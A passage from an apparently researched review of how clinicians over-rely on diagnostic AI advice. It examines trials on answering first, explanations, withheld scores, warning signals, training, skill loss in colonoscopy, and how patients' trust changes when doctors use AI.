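Neither measure works well on a task this hard. Without AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would show no change in accuracy. The deference label, in contrast, can include physicians who did not defer. A physician with an 11.5% chance of recognising each condition would miss two photographs in a row 78% of the time, and could then be labelled deferential even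 if she ignored the AI on both.

The groups were also small. Two orders and four kinds of display make eight conditions with about 19 physicians in each, so a rise of 19 points amounts to roughly four people. Among the public, showing the AI's advice first raised the share of deferential participants by 8.4 points on average, which could be due to chance.

The study and the anchoring experiments with pathologists give some support to Columbia DBMI's claim that doctors' ability to catch AI errors "depends on thinking for themselves first," but they don't establish it. Nobody has yet shown with a reasonable number of clinicians that answering first leads to fewer wrong decisions when the AI is wrong.

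Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues also spent 57 seconds longer per case when they answered first, although that difference could be due to chance. For a doctor with 30 patients a day, it would add up to nearly half an hour. Six of the 43 physicians who were supposed to answer first did not follow the instructions in every case, even with a facilitator on hand. In a busy clinic, clinicians who are required to enter a first diagnosis could start typing one-word guesses, much as they click any override reason to clear the screen.

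Clinicians may still defer to the AI after reaching their own answer. The residents who deferred to it in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* had already read the mammograms alone.

In a real consultation there may be no obvious moment to ask physicians for a first answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a voice-based system that made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information, and reported a sign of overreliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real care, is more reassuring. A classifier could hardly tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not, so the physicians probably weren't copying its assessments wholesale. But comparing whole sets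 of notes could easily miss a few wrong diagnoses that a doctor had picked up from the chatbot.

### Explaining the advice

An explanation can help a clinician check advice, but it can also persuade her to accept it. Suppose the software labels the seventy-year-old man's ECG as atrial fibrillation and displays its reason, that the small regular waves of a normal rhythm are missing. A doctor who reads ECGs well can look for those waves and reject the advice if she finds them. A doctor who is unsure what the waves look like can't make that check, so the explanation only gives her another reason to believe the software.

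In the skin study, 623 members of the public judged whether each of 12 moles was melanoma or harmless. They judged every image twice, once with the AI's suggestion and once without it, and half of the experimental conditions showed the suggestion first. The AI was right on 10 of the 12. The table shows how much more or less accurate people were with the AI than without it, in percentage points.

| What appeared with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
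|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map of the important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM explanation in plain language | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma. The LLM justified the diagnosis by noting that the mole's two halves did not match, which sounded reasonable because asymmetry is a recognised warning sign.

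LLM explanations still gave the best overall result, because the AI was usually right. Compared with a bare answer, they gained 4.8 points when the AI was right and lost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, LLM explanations would beat a bare answer whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A designer who looked only at average accuracy would choose the display that misled people most when the AI was wrong.

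By contrast, physicians' first-choice accuracy rose by about 26 points when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, and by about 18 points with an LLM explanation. MIT News reported that clinicians performed best with no explanation, but the difference could easily be due to chance (the interval runs from 21 points worse with the LLM to 4 points better). However, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely with an LLM explanation (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08), which could help a doctor decide when to ask a colleague.

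### The radiology experiment

Radiologists seem to have done better with explanations. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short history and at least one scan. One group worked without an LLM. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

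Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without an LLM. They were also right 7.2 points more often (0.3 to 14.2) than those who saw the largely unexplained diagnosis, and 9.7 points more often (3.2 to 16.3) than those who saw the list. The ranges in the table depend on whether the LLM's explanation was correct.

| Format | LLM's diagnosis was right | Radiologists followed it when right | Radiologists followed it when wrong |
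|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 75% | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 65% | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91% to 94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify the LLM's mistakes. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning (30%) as with almost no explanation (25% to 31%). The reasoning does seem to have made them more willing to follow the LLM when it was right.

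The LLM's accuracy also differed between formats, which further complicates the comparison. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed some of its diagnoses, so it was right in 16 of the 20 cases. It was right in 15 in the unexplained format, and the top diagnosis in the list was right in 13. The one extra correct case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 percentage points between the reasoning and unexplained formats. The three extra correct cases compared with the list could account for up to 15 points, which is more than the gap between those two formats.

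The researchers tried to remove this difference in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the LLM's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the reasoning still had an advantage. When they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, it had no significant advantage. Accuracy on those cases was 94% with the reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the unexplained diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this second analysis excludes the cases in which the format most affected the LLM's accuracy. In a separate analysis that adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, neither the 7.2-point nor the 9.7-point advantage remained statistically significant at the 5% level.

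The list may well be a bad format when the AI is often wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so doctors stop considering others. But the LLM was wrong on more cases in this format, and a one-step study can't show how many of the shared errors radiologists would have made anyway.

### Why the explanation studies differ

In the skin study, explanations did not improve physicians' accuracy. A separate image model made the diagnosis before the LLM wrote a justification, so the AI's answer stayed the same and only what appeared beside it changed. This makes the study a cleaner test of explanations than the radiology study, in which the format also changed the AI's diagnosis.

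The tasks may also explain part of the difference. Radiologists had a written history as well as a scan, so they could quickly check facts that the LLM's reasoning drew from the history, such as a patient's years of blindness in one eye. Physicians in the skin study had only a photograph. A doctor who is unsure what she is looking at can't easily dispute an explanation based on, for example, a rash's scaly border.

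Expertise could matter for the same reason. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years' medical experience and were working in their own specialty, whereas the primary care physicians had an average of six years in practice and recognised few of the skin conditions unaided. But if weak skills make people easy to persuade, these physicians should have gained a lot from LLM explanations when the AI was right, as the public did. Instead, they gained less from LLM explanations than from any other display. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians treated the LLM's text with caution, which would be consistent with this result, but the pattern may be due to chance because there were fewer than 40 physicians per display.

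A better experiment would show the same specialists the same diagnoses, some of them wrong, with and without reasoning. Until then, the safest reading is that explanations help clinicians follow good advice but do not reliably help them reject bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, similarly concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Explanations also take time to read. The step-by-step ones averaged 189 words, three times as long as the standard output.

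### Withholding uncertain advice

Software can keep clinicians from following wrong advice by not showing it to them. In selective prediction, the software shows its output when it is likely to be right and otherwise displays a message telling the clinician to decide for herself. Developers usually evaluate this by simulation, assuming that when the AI shows no output, a clinician will behave as if she had no AI.

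In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians. The written cases described patients with acute respiratory failure, which can be caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) or any combination of them. Pneumonia is treated with antibiotics, heart failure with diuretics and COPD with steroids. The AI scored each cause separately, so it could withhold one score and show the other two.

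Clinicians handled three cases without AI and then six with it. For the six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every AI score and 134 to see a version designed to withhold wrong scores and display "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only the scores that the system would withhold, about 89% of which were wrong.

| | No AI | Score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
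| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Gave a treatment the patient did not need | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed a treatment the patient needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 12 points, and withholding the scores recovered 5 of them, entirely by reducing unnecessary treatments. Clinicians missed needed treatments just as often when the AI withheld the scores as when it gave wrong advice. For every 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians missed 11 more when the scores were withheld than when they had no AI. Diagnoses followed the same trend.

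Jabbour and colleagues suggest this may happen because clinicians read the software's silence as a "no", or because they give more weight to the causes still on the screen, which come to mind more easily. If the software marks heart failure as likely and defers on pneumonia, a doctor may prescribe the diuretic, think she has explained the breathlessness, and forget the antibiotic, which would be an omission error. A green tick at Penda carries a similar risk.

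Clinicians made these errors even though all of them had ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", so a one-off notice was evidently not enough. Software could instead hide all three scores whenever one is uncertain, which would avoid drawing attention to the other two but would also withhold good advice. It could also ask clinicians to rate the cause with no score before they move on. Participants in the experiment already did something similar by rating the likelihood of all three causes, and they still missed treatments.

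Some of the increase over working without AI may be due to tiredness, because the cases without AI always came first. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two AI groups, which saw their cases at the same stage.

Experience with decision-support tools may help clinicians miss fewer treatments when the AI defers. Clinicians who had used such a tool before missed treatments 2 points more often when the AI deferred than when they had no AI, compared with 13 points more often among those who had not. The study was not designed to test this, and the experienced group included more physicians and fewer nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

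Whether it is worth missing some needed treatments to avoid unnecessary ones depends on the disease. In respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one, because delaying antibiotics in a severe infection is dangerous. The trade could be worthwhile when the treatment is riskier than the disease.

The bigger obstacle is knowing which advice to withhold. Jabbour and colleagues used the correct diagnoses to identify every wrong score, but hospital software would have to predict which scores are wrong. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and its filter withholds 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. In every 100 answers, it withholds 7 wrong ones and 9 right ones. If withholding a wrong answer raises the clinician's accuracy by 5 points, as in this study, and withholding a right one lowers it by 10, the filter reduces accuracy overall. The 10-point loss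 is hypothetical because the study did not measure the effect of withholding right advice, but a developer would need that figure before turning on such a filter.

### Warning about likely error

A warning leaves the advice on the screen and indicates how far the clinician should trust it. In principle, she still benefits from correct advice and checks doubtful cases more carefully.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of such a warning in Pakistan. It follows the team's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI each evaluated six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three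 of the six recommendations.

The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw a nudge, a cue that steers people's attention without restricting what they can do. The nudge included a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a numerical rating of the particular recommendation, with a red, orange or green signal. These colours flagged problems in the AI's advice, whereas Penda's flag problems in the clinician's own entries.

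*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the trial's registry entry as reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes how the signal worked. Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The signal was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green if all three ratings were 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and turn the signal red.

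Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), according to Qazi and colleagues, so the benefit could be substantial or very small. The score covered all of a physician's reasoning but depended mostly on the final diagnosis. Naming the most accurate diagnosis earned 18 points, while each plausible alternative or correct supporting finding earned one (Syfrah, 2026, another copy of the registry entry).

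The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, so it doesn't show how the nudge worked. The nudge may have helped only on the three cases with planted errors, by about 15 points. But a gain of 20 points on those cases and a loss of 5 on the others would give almost the same average, and would mean that the warnings also led physicians to reject some good advice. The trial tested the accuracy reminder and the coloured signals together, so either could have produced most of the effect.

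### Whether the signals would work in practice

A hospital could obtain signals like these, since all three rating models were commercially available. It would have to pay for several more model calls per recommendation, wait for the answers, and possibly send patient data to three companies. The trial generated ChatGPT's recommendations in advance, so producing the advice caused no delay. Similar signals would be harder to obtain for software that reads scans, because a hospital may not have three other models that can judge the same image.

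Accuracy is a more serious concern. The researchers inserted the errors in the trial, and a model that can solve the case has a good chance of spotting them. ChatGPT's own mistakes may be much harder to catch. GPT-5.1 was one of the three raters, so it would be rating its own answers, and the other two models may share some of its blind spots. If all three were confidently wrong, the signal would turn green, which would encourage the doctor to stop checking.

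The trial's mix of cases would make even a fairly good signal look more reliable than it would be where wrong recommendations are rarer. A signal might, for example, show red on 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. When half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 100 recommendations produce 50 red signals, and 40 of those are justified. When only 10% are wrong, 100 recommendations produce 26 red signals, and only 8 are justified. A doctor who finds that about two out of three red signals are false alarms may start to ignore them, as clinicians do with drug alerts.

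Developers could check this before another trial by running the signals on errors an AI has made in real care. They could start with Penda's 1,000 reviewed red alerts. If the three models marked most of the unsafe advice red and little of the safe advice, the signals would be worth testing in a clinic.

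## What training does and does not change

Unlike displays and warnings, which change what clinicians see beside the AI's advice, training is meant to change how they handle that advice, whether or not a warning appears. Some hospitals may soon be legally required to provide training, as the Right to Override Act proposes for US employers, but "AI training" covers at least four different activities.

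| Training | What it should change | Tests with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| General AI literacy | She knows how AI models work and why they fail, so she questions their output | Studies of trained clinicians, none with an untrained group |
| Instruction on one system's limits | She knows where this program tends to go wrong and checks those cases more carefully | No randomised test known |
| Practice with planted errors | She has seen the software fail and keeps checking afterwards | Randomised experiments with engineering students, none known with clinicians |
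| Feedback on her own overrides | She learns which of her past overrides were right | Partly tried at Penda, without a separate test |

For the ECG software, the first kind of training would teach a doctor that models can be wrong even when they report high confidence. The second would teach her that this program often mistakes interference for atrial fibrillation. In the third, she would read tracings that the program had misread in this way, and a teacher would show her which errors she had missed. In the fourth, a cardiologist would review the program's readings that she had rejected the previous month and tell her how many she had been right to reject.

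### Twenty hours of AI training

The most direct evidence on AI literacy comes from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult their usual references and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o).

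The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered and another 22 to receive them with errors inserted into three of the six. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, called for subtle but clinically significant errors that a trained doctor should be able to identify. Without knowing which group an answer came from, three physicians graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

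Physicians given the unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given the altered advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group received sound advice on half of its cases. If the whole loss came from the three cases with planted errors, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. If the rest lost nothing, those who consulted it lost an average of about 40 points on the cases with planted errors.

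Part of that loss reflects missing help rather than harm, because the comparison group had sound advice on all six cases and the other group did not. Good advice probably helped these physicians a lot. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial in Pakistan, 58 AI-trained physicians completed a similar exercise. Those with access to an LLM scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. Qazi and colleagues had no group working without ChatGPT, so their trial can't show whether physicians who saw the altered advice did worse than they would have done alone.

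The trial also cannot show whether the course helped. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken it, so nobody knows how untrained physicians would have handled the same cases. They might have lost 25 points, in which case the course prevented nearly half of the damage, or 14, in which case it made no difference. They might even have lost only 8, if the course mainly made physicians more comfortable with ChatGPT. The trial does show that physicians were still vulnerable after 20 hours of training. The later trial of coloured warnings by Qazi and colleagues has the same limitation, because it too enrolled only AI-trained physicians.

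The earlier Pakistani trial can't support the opposite conclusion, that training is what makes LLMs useful. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that LLMs may help more when physicians also receive AI-literacy training. The gain in Pakistan was large, while GPT-4 barely helped in the trial by Goh and colleagues, but training may not explain the difference. Without AI, physicians scored 42.6% in Pakistan and 74% in Goh's trial, so the Pakistani physicians had far more room to improve, trained or not.

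In a commentary, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection to the Qazi trial, arguing that any wrong information might have had the same effect. If so, the trial measured the effect of bad information on physicians rather than a bias towards machines. This objection has some support from the experiment in which wrong advice did similar harm whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human.

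To settle the question for these cases, researchers could give the same altered text to two groups of physicians, attributing it to ChatGPT in one and to a senior colleague in the other. A third group would work without advice, to show how many physicians reach the wrong diagnosis on their own. If the text caused as many errors under both labels, the problem would not be specific to AI. Hospitals have to deal with the errors either way, but the result would affect what they should teach. A course on LLMs makes sense if the AI label matters; otherwise, physicians may need practice in weighing advice from any source.

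### Shorter courses

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. The 185 students then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They seem to have noticed that the AI had changed their answers, but not whether it had improved them. The abstract doesn't mention a comparison group that skipped the lecture.

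*Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop in which internal medicine residents prompted an LLM about a fictional patient and learned a method for appraising its output. The share who felt confident in appraising AI output rose from 60.4% to 79.5%, and the share concerned about inaccurate predictions rose from 69.8% to 88.6%. The surveys were anonymous, so the organisers couldn't match each resident's answers, and only 44 people completed the second survey, down from 53 for the first. More importantly, the surveys measured attitudes, not whether a resident could catch a wrong answer. A resident who leaves more worried about AI and more confident in appraising it might check its output more carefully, or she might just trust her existing checks more.

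### Practice with planted errors

Research on industrial automation offers better evidence, because some of it compared different kinds of training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students run the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. Half of them also experienced failures during training, when the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten faults. The experimenter gave these students feedback on how well they had detected faults.

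In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. About 8 of the 10 students who had only been warned failed to notice the fault in time (80%), compared with about 2 of the 11 who had experienced failures in training (18%). When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the groups did about equally well, with 22% of the warning-only group and 18% of the other group failing to notice. The warning-only students seem to have learned something from the first miss that they had not learned from the warning.

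Practice with missed faults did not stop students from following a wrong diagnosis. At the end of the test, the aid raised an alarm but named the wrong fault, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with little difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system any more closely when no alarm was showing. Practice may therefore need to include every kind of failure. For example, a radiologist who trains on false marks on mammograms may be no better at finding a cancer that the software leaves unmarked.

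Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation* (2010) used a similar simulation with 88 students, all of whom also received a warning. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave every student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. This last diagnosis misled 9 of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure (20%) and 2 of the 44 who had seen one (4.5%).

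Among students who saw the longer run of correct diagnoses, trust in the aid fell after the early failure and slowly recovered, but their checking stayed high. They looked at 97% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% among students who had seen no failure, and the two groups took about the same time to decide.

Of the 11 students whom the final diagnosis misled, 5 had looked at every reading they needed to check it. Four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen, and the fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway. A hospital that counts how often clinicians open the underlying scan or notes could therefore overestimate how often they verify the AI's advice.

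These experiments may overstate how much practice would help in a clinic. The students met the final failure within hours of the first, so the results don't show whether the benefit lasts for months. Neither paper reports whether bad experiences made students reject correct diagnoses. The students had also spent about four hours learning to find faults without the aid, and Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only those who passed a test. The readings always contained enough information to expose a wrong diagnosis, whereas a doctor can still be unsure after reading all of a patient's notes.

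*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that Manzey co-wrote, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The 2010 experiment fits that conclusion if "prevented" means eliminated entirely, since two students with earlier experience of failure still followed the wrong diagnosis. But a fall from nine errors to two would still be a welcome improvement for a hospital.

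No clinical trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to this kind of practice. Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and found only the Qazi trial relevant to whether training protects physicians from wrong advice. The review excluded preprints and did not aim to be exhaustive, so it may have missed relevant studies. No known clinical trial isolates the effect of any AI training on how clinicians respond to wrong advice.

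### Learning from outcomes

Clinicians might need less training if everyday experience taught them when the software is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments. Physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but both halves responded identically. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each half from 0 to 100.

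| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
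| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' average rating was almost exactly right for the "low sensitivity" patients and too high for the others. In the second, they rated a drug that had no effect nearly as highly as the one that worked.

Physicians may have missed the evidence against the labels because of how they used them. To find out whether a drug works, a physician has to compare patients who took it with patients who didn't. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, which left only 3 for comparison. This can't be the whole explanation, because the average physician in the second experiment left about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover anyway. That was good evidence that the drug was useless, yet the average physician still rated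 it 47 out of 100.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. At work, they normally rely on classification systems that other people have validated. These reasons justify their treatment decisions better than their final ratings, which they made after seeing all 60 outcomes. The experiments also had no group that saw the same labels without mention of AI, so they don't show that attributing the labels to AI made learning harder. Members of the public had made similar mistakes in the team's earlier experiments, which did not emphasise AI.

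In the first experiment, neither physicians' attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability clearly predicted how often they gave the drug. A course that only makes clinicians more wary of AI in general might therefore change their decisions very little.

Overriding AI in real care poses the same problem of comparison. Suppose a doctor follows the ECG software and starts an anticoagulant, and the patient has no stroke. The drug may have prevented one, or the patient may never have needed it. The doctor would learn more if a cardiologist reread the tracing and told her whether the software had been right. But even clear feedback may not be enough. Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study received the answer after every case and still accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

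Penda's coaching came close to feedback of this kind, and first-check red alerts became less common during the coaching. Korom and colleagues saw the same improvement when they looked only at history-taking, so it can't be explained entirely by better histories leading to better diagnoses and treatments. But the left-in-red rate counted justified refusals as failures, so officers could learn from it to avoid common mistakes and to follow the AI, not to recognise the AI's errors.

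### Why overriding requires independent skill

Training clinicians to be sceptical of AI helps only if they can recognise a wrong answer when they look for one. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and a course makes a doctor suspicious enough to reject one recommendation in five, but she can't tell which ones are wrong. In 100 cases, she would on average correct 2 errors and introduce 18.

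Sánchez cites evidence that knowledge gaps contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as cognitive biases do, and that attempts to correct only the biases have had inconsistent results. Clinical training may therefore reduce overreliance more than a course about AI would. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, tentatively supports this. Residents at the higher level of training were much less susceptible to automation bias when judging written breast-imaging cases (odds ratio 0.09), but with so few residents, the true effect could be much smaller.

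Trainees who learn alongside an AI may also pick up its mistakes. In an experiment by Vicente (2025), people classified tissue samples for an invented disease, some with help from a simulated AI that consistently misjudged one type of sample. When the people who had this help later worked without it, they still got that type wrong more often than people who had never used the AI. A trainee who has learned an AI's error is poorly prepared to override it.

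### Detection after routine AI use

Experienced clinicians may lose some of their skill. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopy. Sánchez describes it in detail. The researchers compared only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers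 adjusted for other factors.

This was an observational comparison of two periods, so something other than AI may have changed between them. Detection may already have been falling, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the time of year may have made a difference. Statistical adjustment can account only for differences that researchers measured.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but looked less carefully when the software was off, because they had got used to waiting for it to point things out. A reminder might fix that, whereas lost skill would need retraining. Three months is also too short to show whether the change lasts.

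A centre could still find more adenomas overall. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, also described by Sánchez, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Weaker unaided detection matters most when the software is unavailable or misses a growth that the doctor then has to find herself. A stronger study would introduce the AI at each centre on a randomly chosen date and have every centre hold some sessions without it before and after that date.

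### A training trial that would answer the question

A trial of AI training needs a group that doesn't get any. Suppose researchers recruit 240 doctors who use the same ECG software and randomly assign 60 to each of four courses, all lasting three hours:

- **ECG teaching:** how to read tracings, with no mention of AI.
- **AI literacy:** how models work, why they fail and how to question them.
- **System limits:** the kinds of tracing that this program often misreads.
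- **Practice with errors:** reading tracings with the program, including some that it gets wrong, with the correct answer after each one.

The courses need to be equally long, because otherwise a benefit could come from spending more time on ECGs. The first group's results also show whether a hospital would do better to spend those hours on clinical skill.

Soon afterwards, each doctor would read 40 new tracings with the AI's answer displayed. The AI would falsely report atrial fibrillation on four of them and miss it on four others. All eight should be errors the program has actually made. The doctors would also read ten tracings without AI, to measure their unaided skill.

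To test feedback, the researchers would then randomly choose half of the doctors in each group to receive a monthly report from a cardiologist. The cardiologist would review recommendations the doctor had followed and those she had overridden, and say which decisions were right. After six months, all the doctors would repeat the test with new tracings to show whether any benefit had lasted.

The main results would be overreliance on the eight wrong answers and underreliance on the 32 right ones. The trial needs to measure both because, with software that is right 90% of the time, a rise in underreliance from 5% to 8% would add more errors than a fall in overreliance from 50% to 30% would remove.

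A small rise in underreliance is much harder to detect than a large fall in overreliance. To have an 80% chance of detecting these changes, the researchers would need about 90 decisions on wrong advice and more than 1,000 on right advice in each group. Sixty doctors would provide 480 decisions on wrong advice and 1,920 on right advice. The extra decisions are useful because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar, so they provide less information than decisions by different doctors. In the Qazi trial, the 22 physicians who saw altered advice faced only 66 cases with sound recommendations.

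Researchers can't plant errors in real patients' care, but they could ask cardiologists to reread a random sample of each doctor's everyday ECGs from the six months, including those where the doctor agreed with the software. That would show whether the doctors who did best on the test also caught more of the software's mistakes at work.

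## How AI use affects patients' trust in clinicians

Patients can rarely tell whether their doctor is good at catching an AI's mistakes. In most consultations they don't see the software's recommendation, so they don't know when the doctor has overridden it. They may learn only that the practice uses AI, and most experiments on trust have tested how people react to that one fact.

### Doctors who say they use AI

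In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025), 1,276 US adults each saw one invented advertisement for a family doctor, like those on billboards or social media. The advertisement either did not mention AI or said that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants then rated the doctor from 1 to 5.

Any mention of AI lowered every rating. Perceived competence fell by 0.14 to 0.27 points, trustworthiness by 0.22 to 0.27 and empathy by 0.18 to 0.28. Willingness to make an appointment fell most, by 0.29 to 0.46 points. The differences between the three uses of AI could be due to chance.

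Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, found larger effects. They asked 1,762 US adults to imagine having moderate symptoms and described a "Doctor M" of average experience and expertise. One group read nothing about AI. The others read that the doctor used AI "such as ChatGPT" either not at all, moderately or extensively to evaluate symptoms and decide on treatments. Chen and Cui reported the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and the table converts them back to the original five-point scale.

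| Experiment | What participants read | Willingness to book or seek help (1 to 5) | Difference from no mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reis and colleagues | No mention of AI | 3.61 | |
| | AI for administration | 3.32 | −0.29 |
| | AI for diagnosis | 3.16 | −0.45 |
| | AI for treatment | 3.15 | −0.46 |
| Chen and Cui | No mention of AI | 3.0 | |
| | Doctor does not use AI | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| | Moderate use | 2.4 | −0.6 |
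| | Extensive use | 2.2 | −0.8 |

A fall of 0.46 points is equivalent to 46 in every 100 people moving down one step on the scale and the rest not moving. Reis and colleagues call their effects relatively small.

Chen and Cui's main result is a coefficient of −0.45 standard deviations, which is about one point on the five-point scale, so it is not the same half-point drop. It compares the two groups whose doctor used AI with the two whose doctor did not. By the same conversion, trust in the doctor as a person fell by about 0.6 points, and trust in the doctor as a professional fell by about 0.8. But the comparison includes the doctor who explicitly avoided AI, who received unusually high ratings. Compared with the profile that didn't mention AI, AI use lowered willingness to seek help by about 0.7 points on average.

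It isn't clear why avoiding AI helped a doctor so much. Participants may have admired the refusal, or the sentence may have made them wonder how many other doctors consult ChatGPT. The name ChatGPT may also explain why the effects were larger than in the advertising study. Chen and Cui suggest that patients may doubt the judgment of a doctor who relies on a general-purpose chatbot. The drop was similar across parties, ages and levels of education, although they had expected Republicans to object more. It was smaller among people who often used AI.

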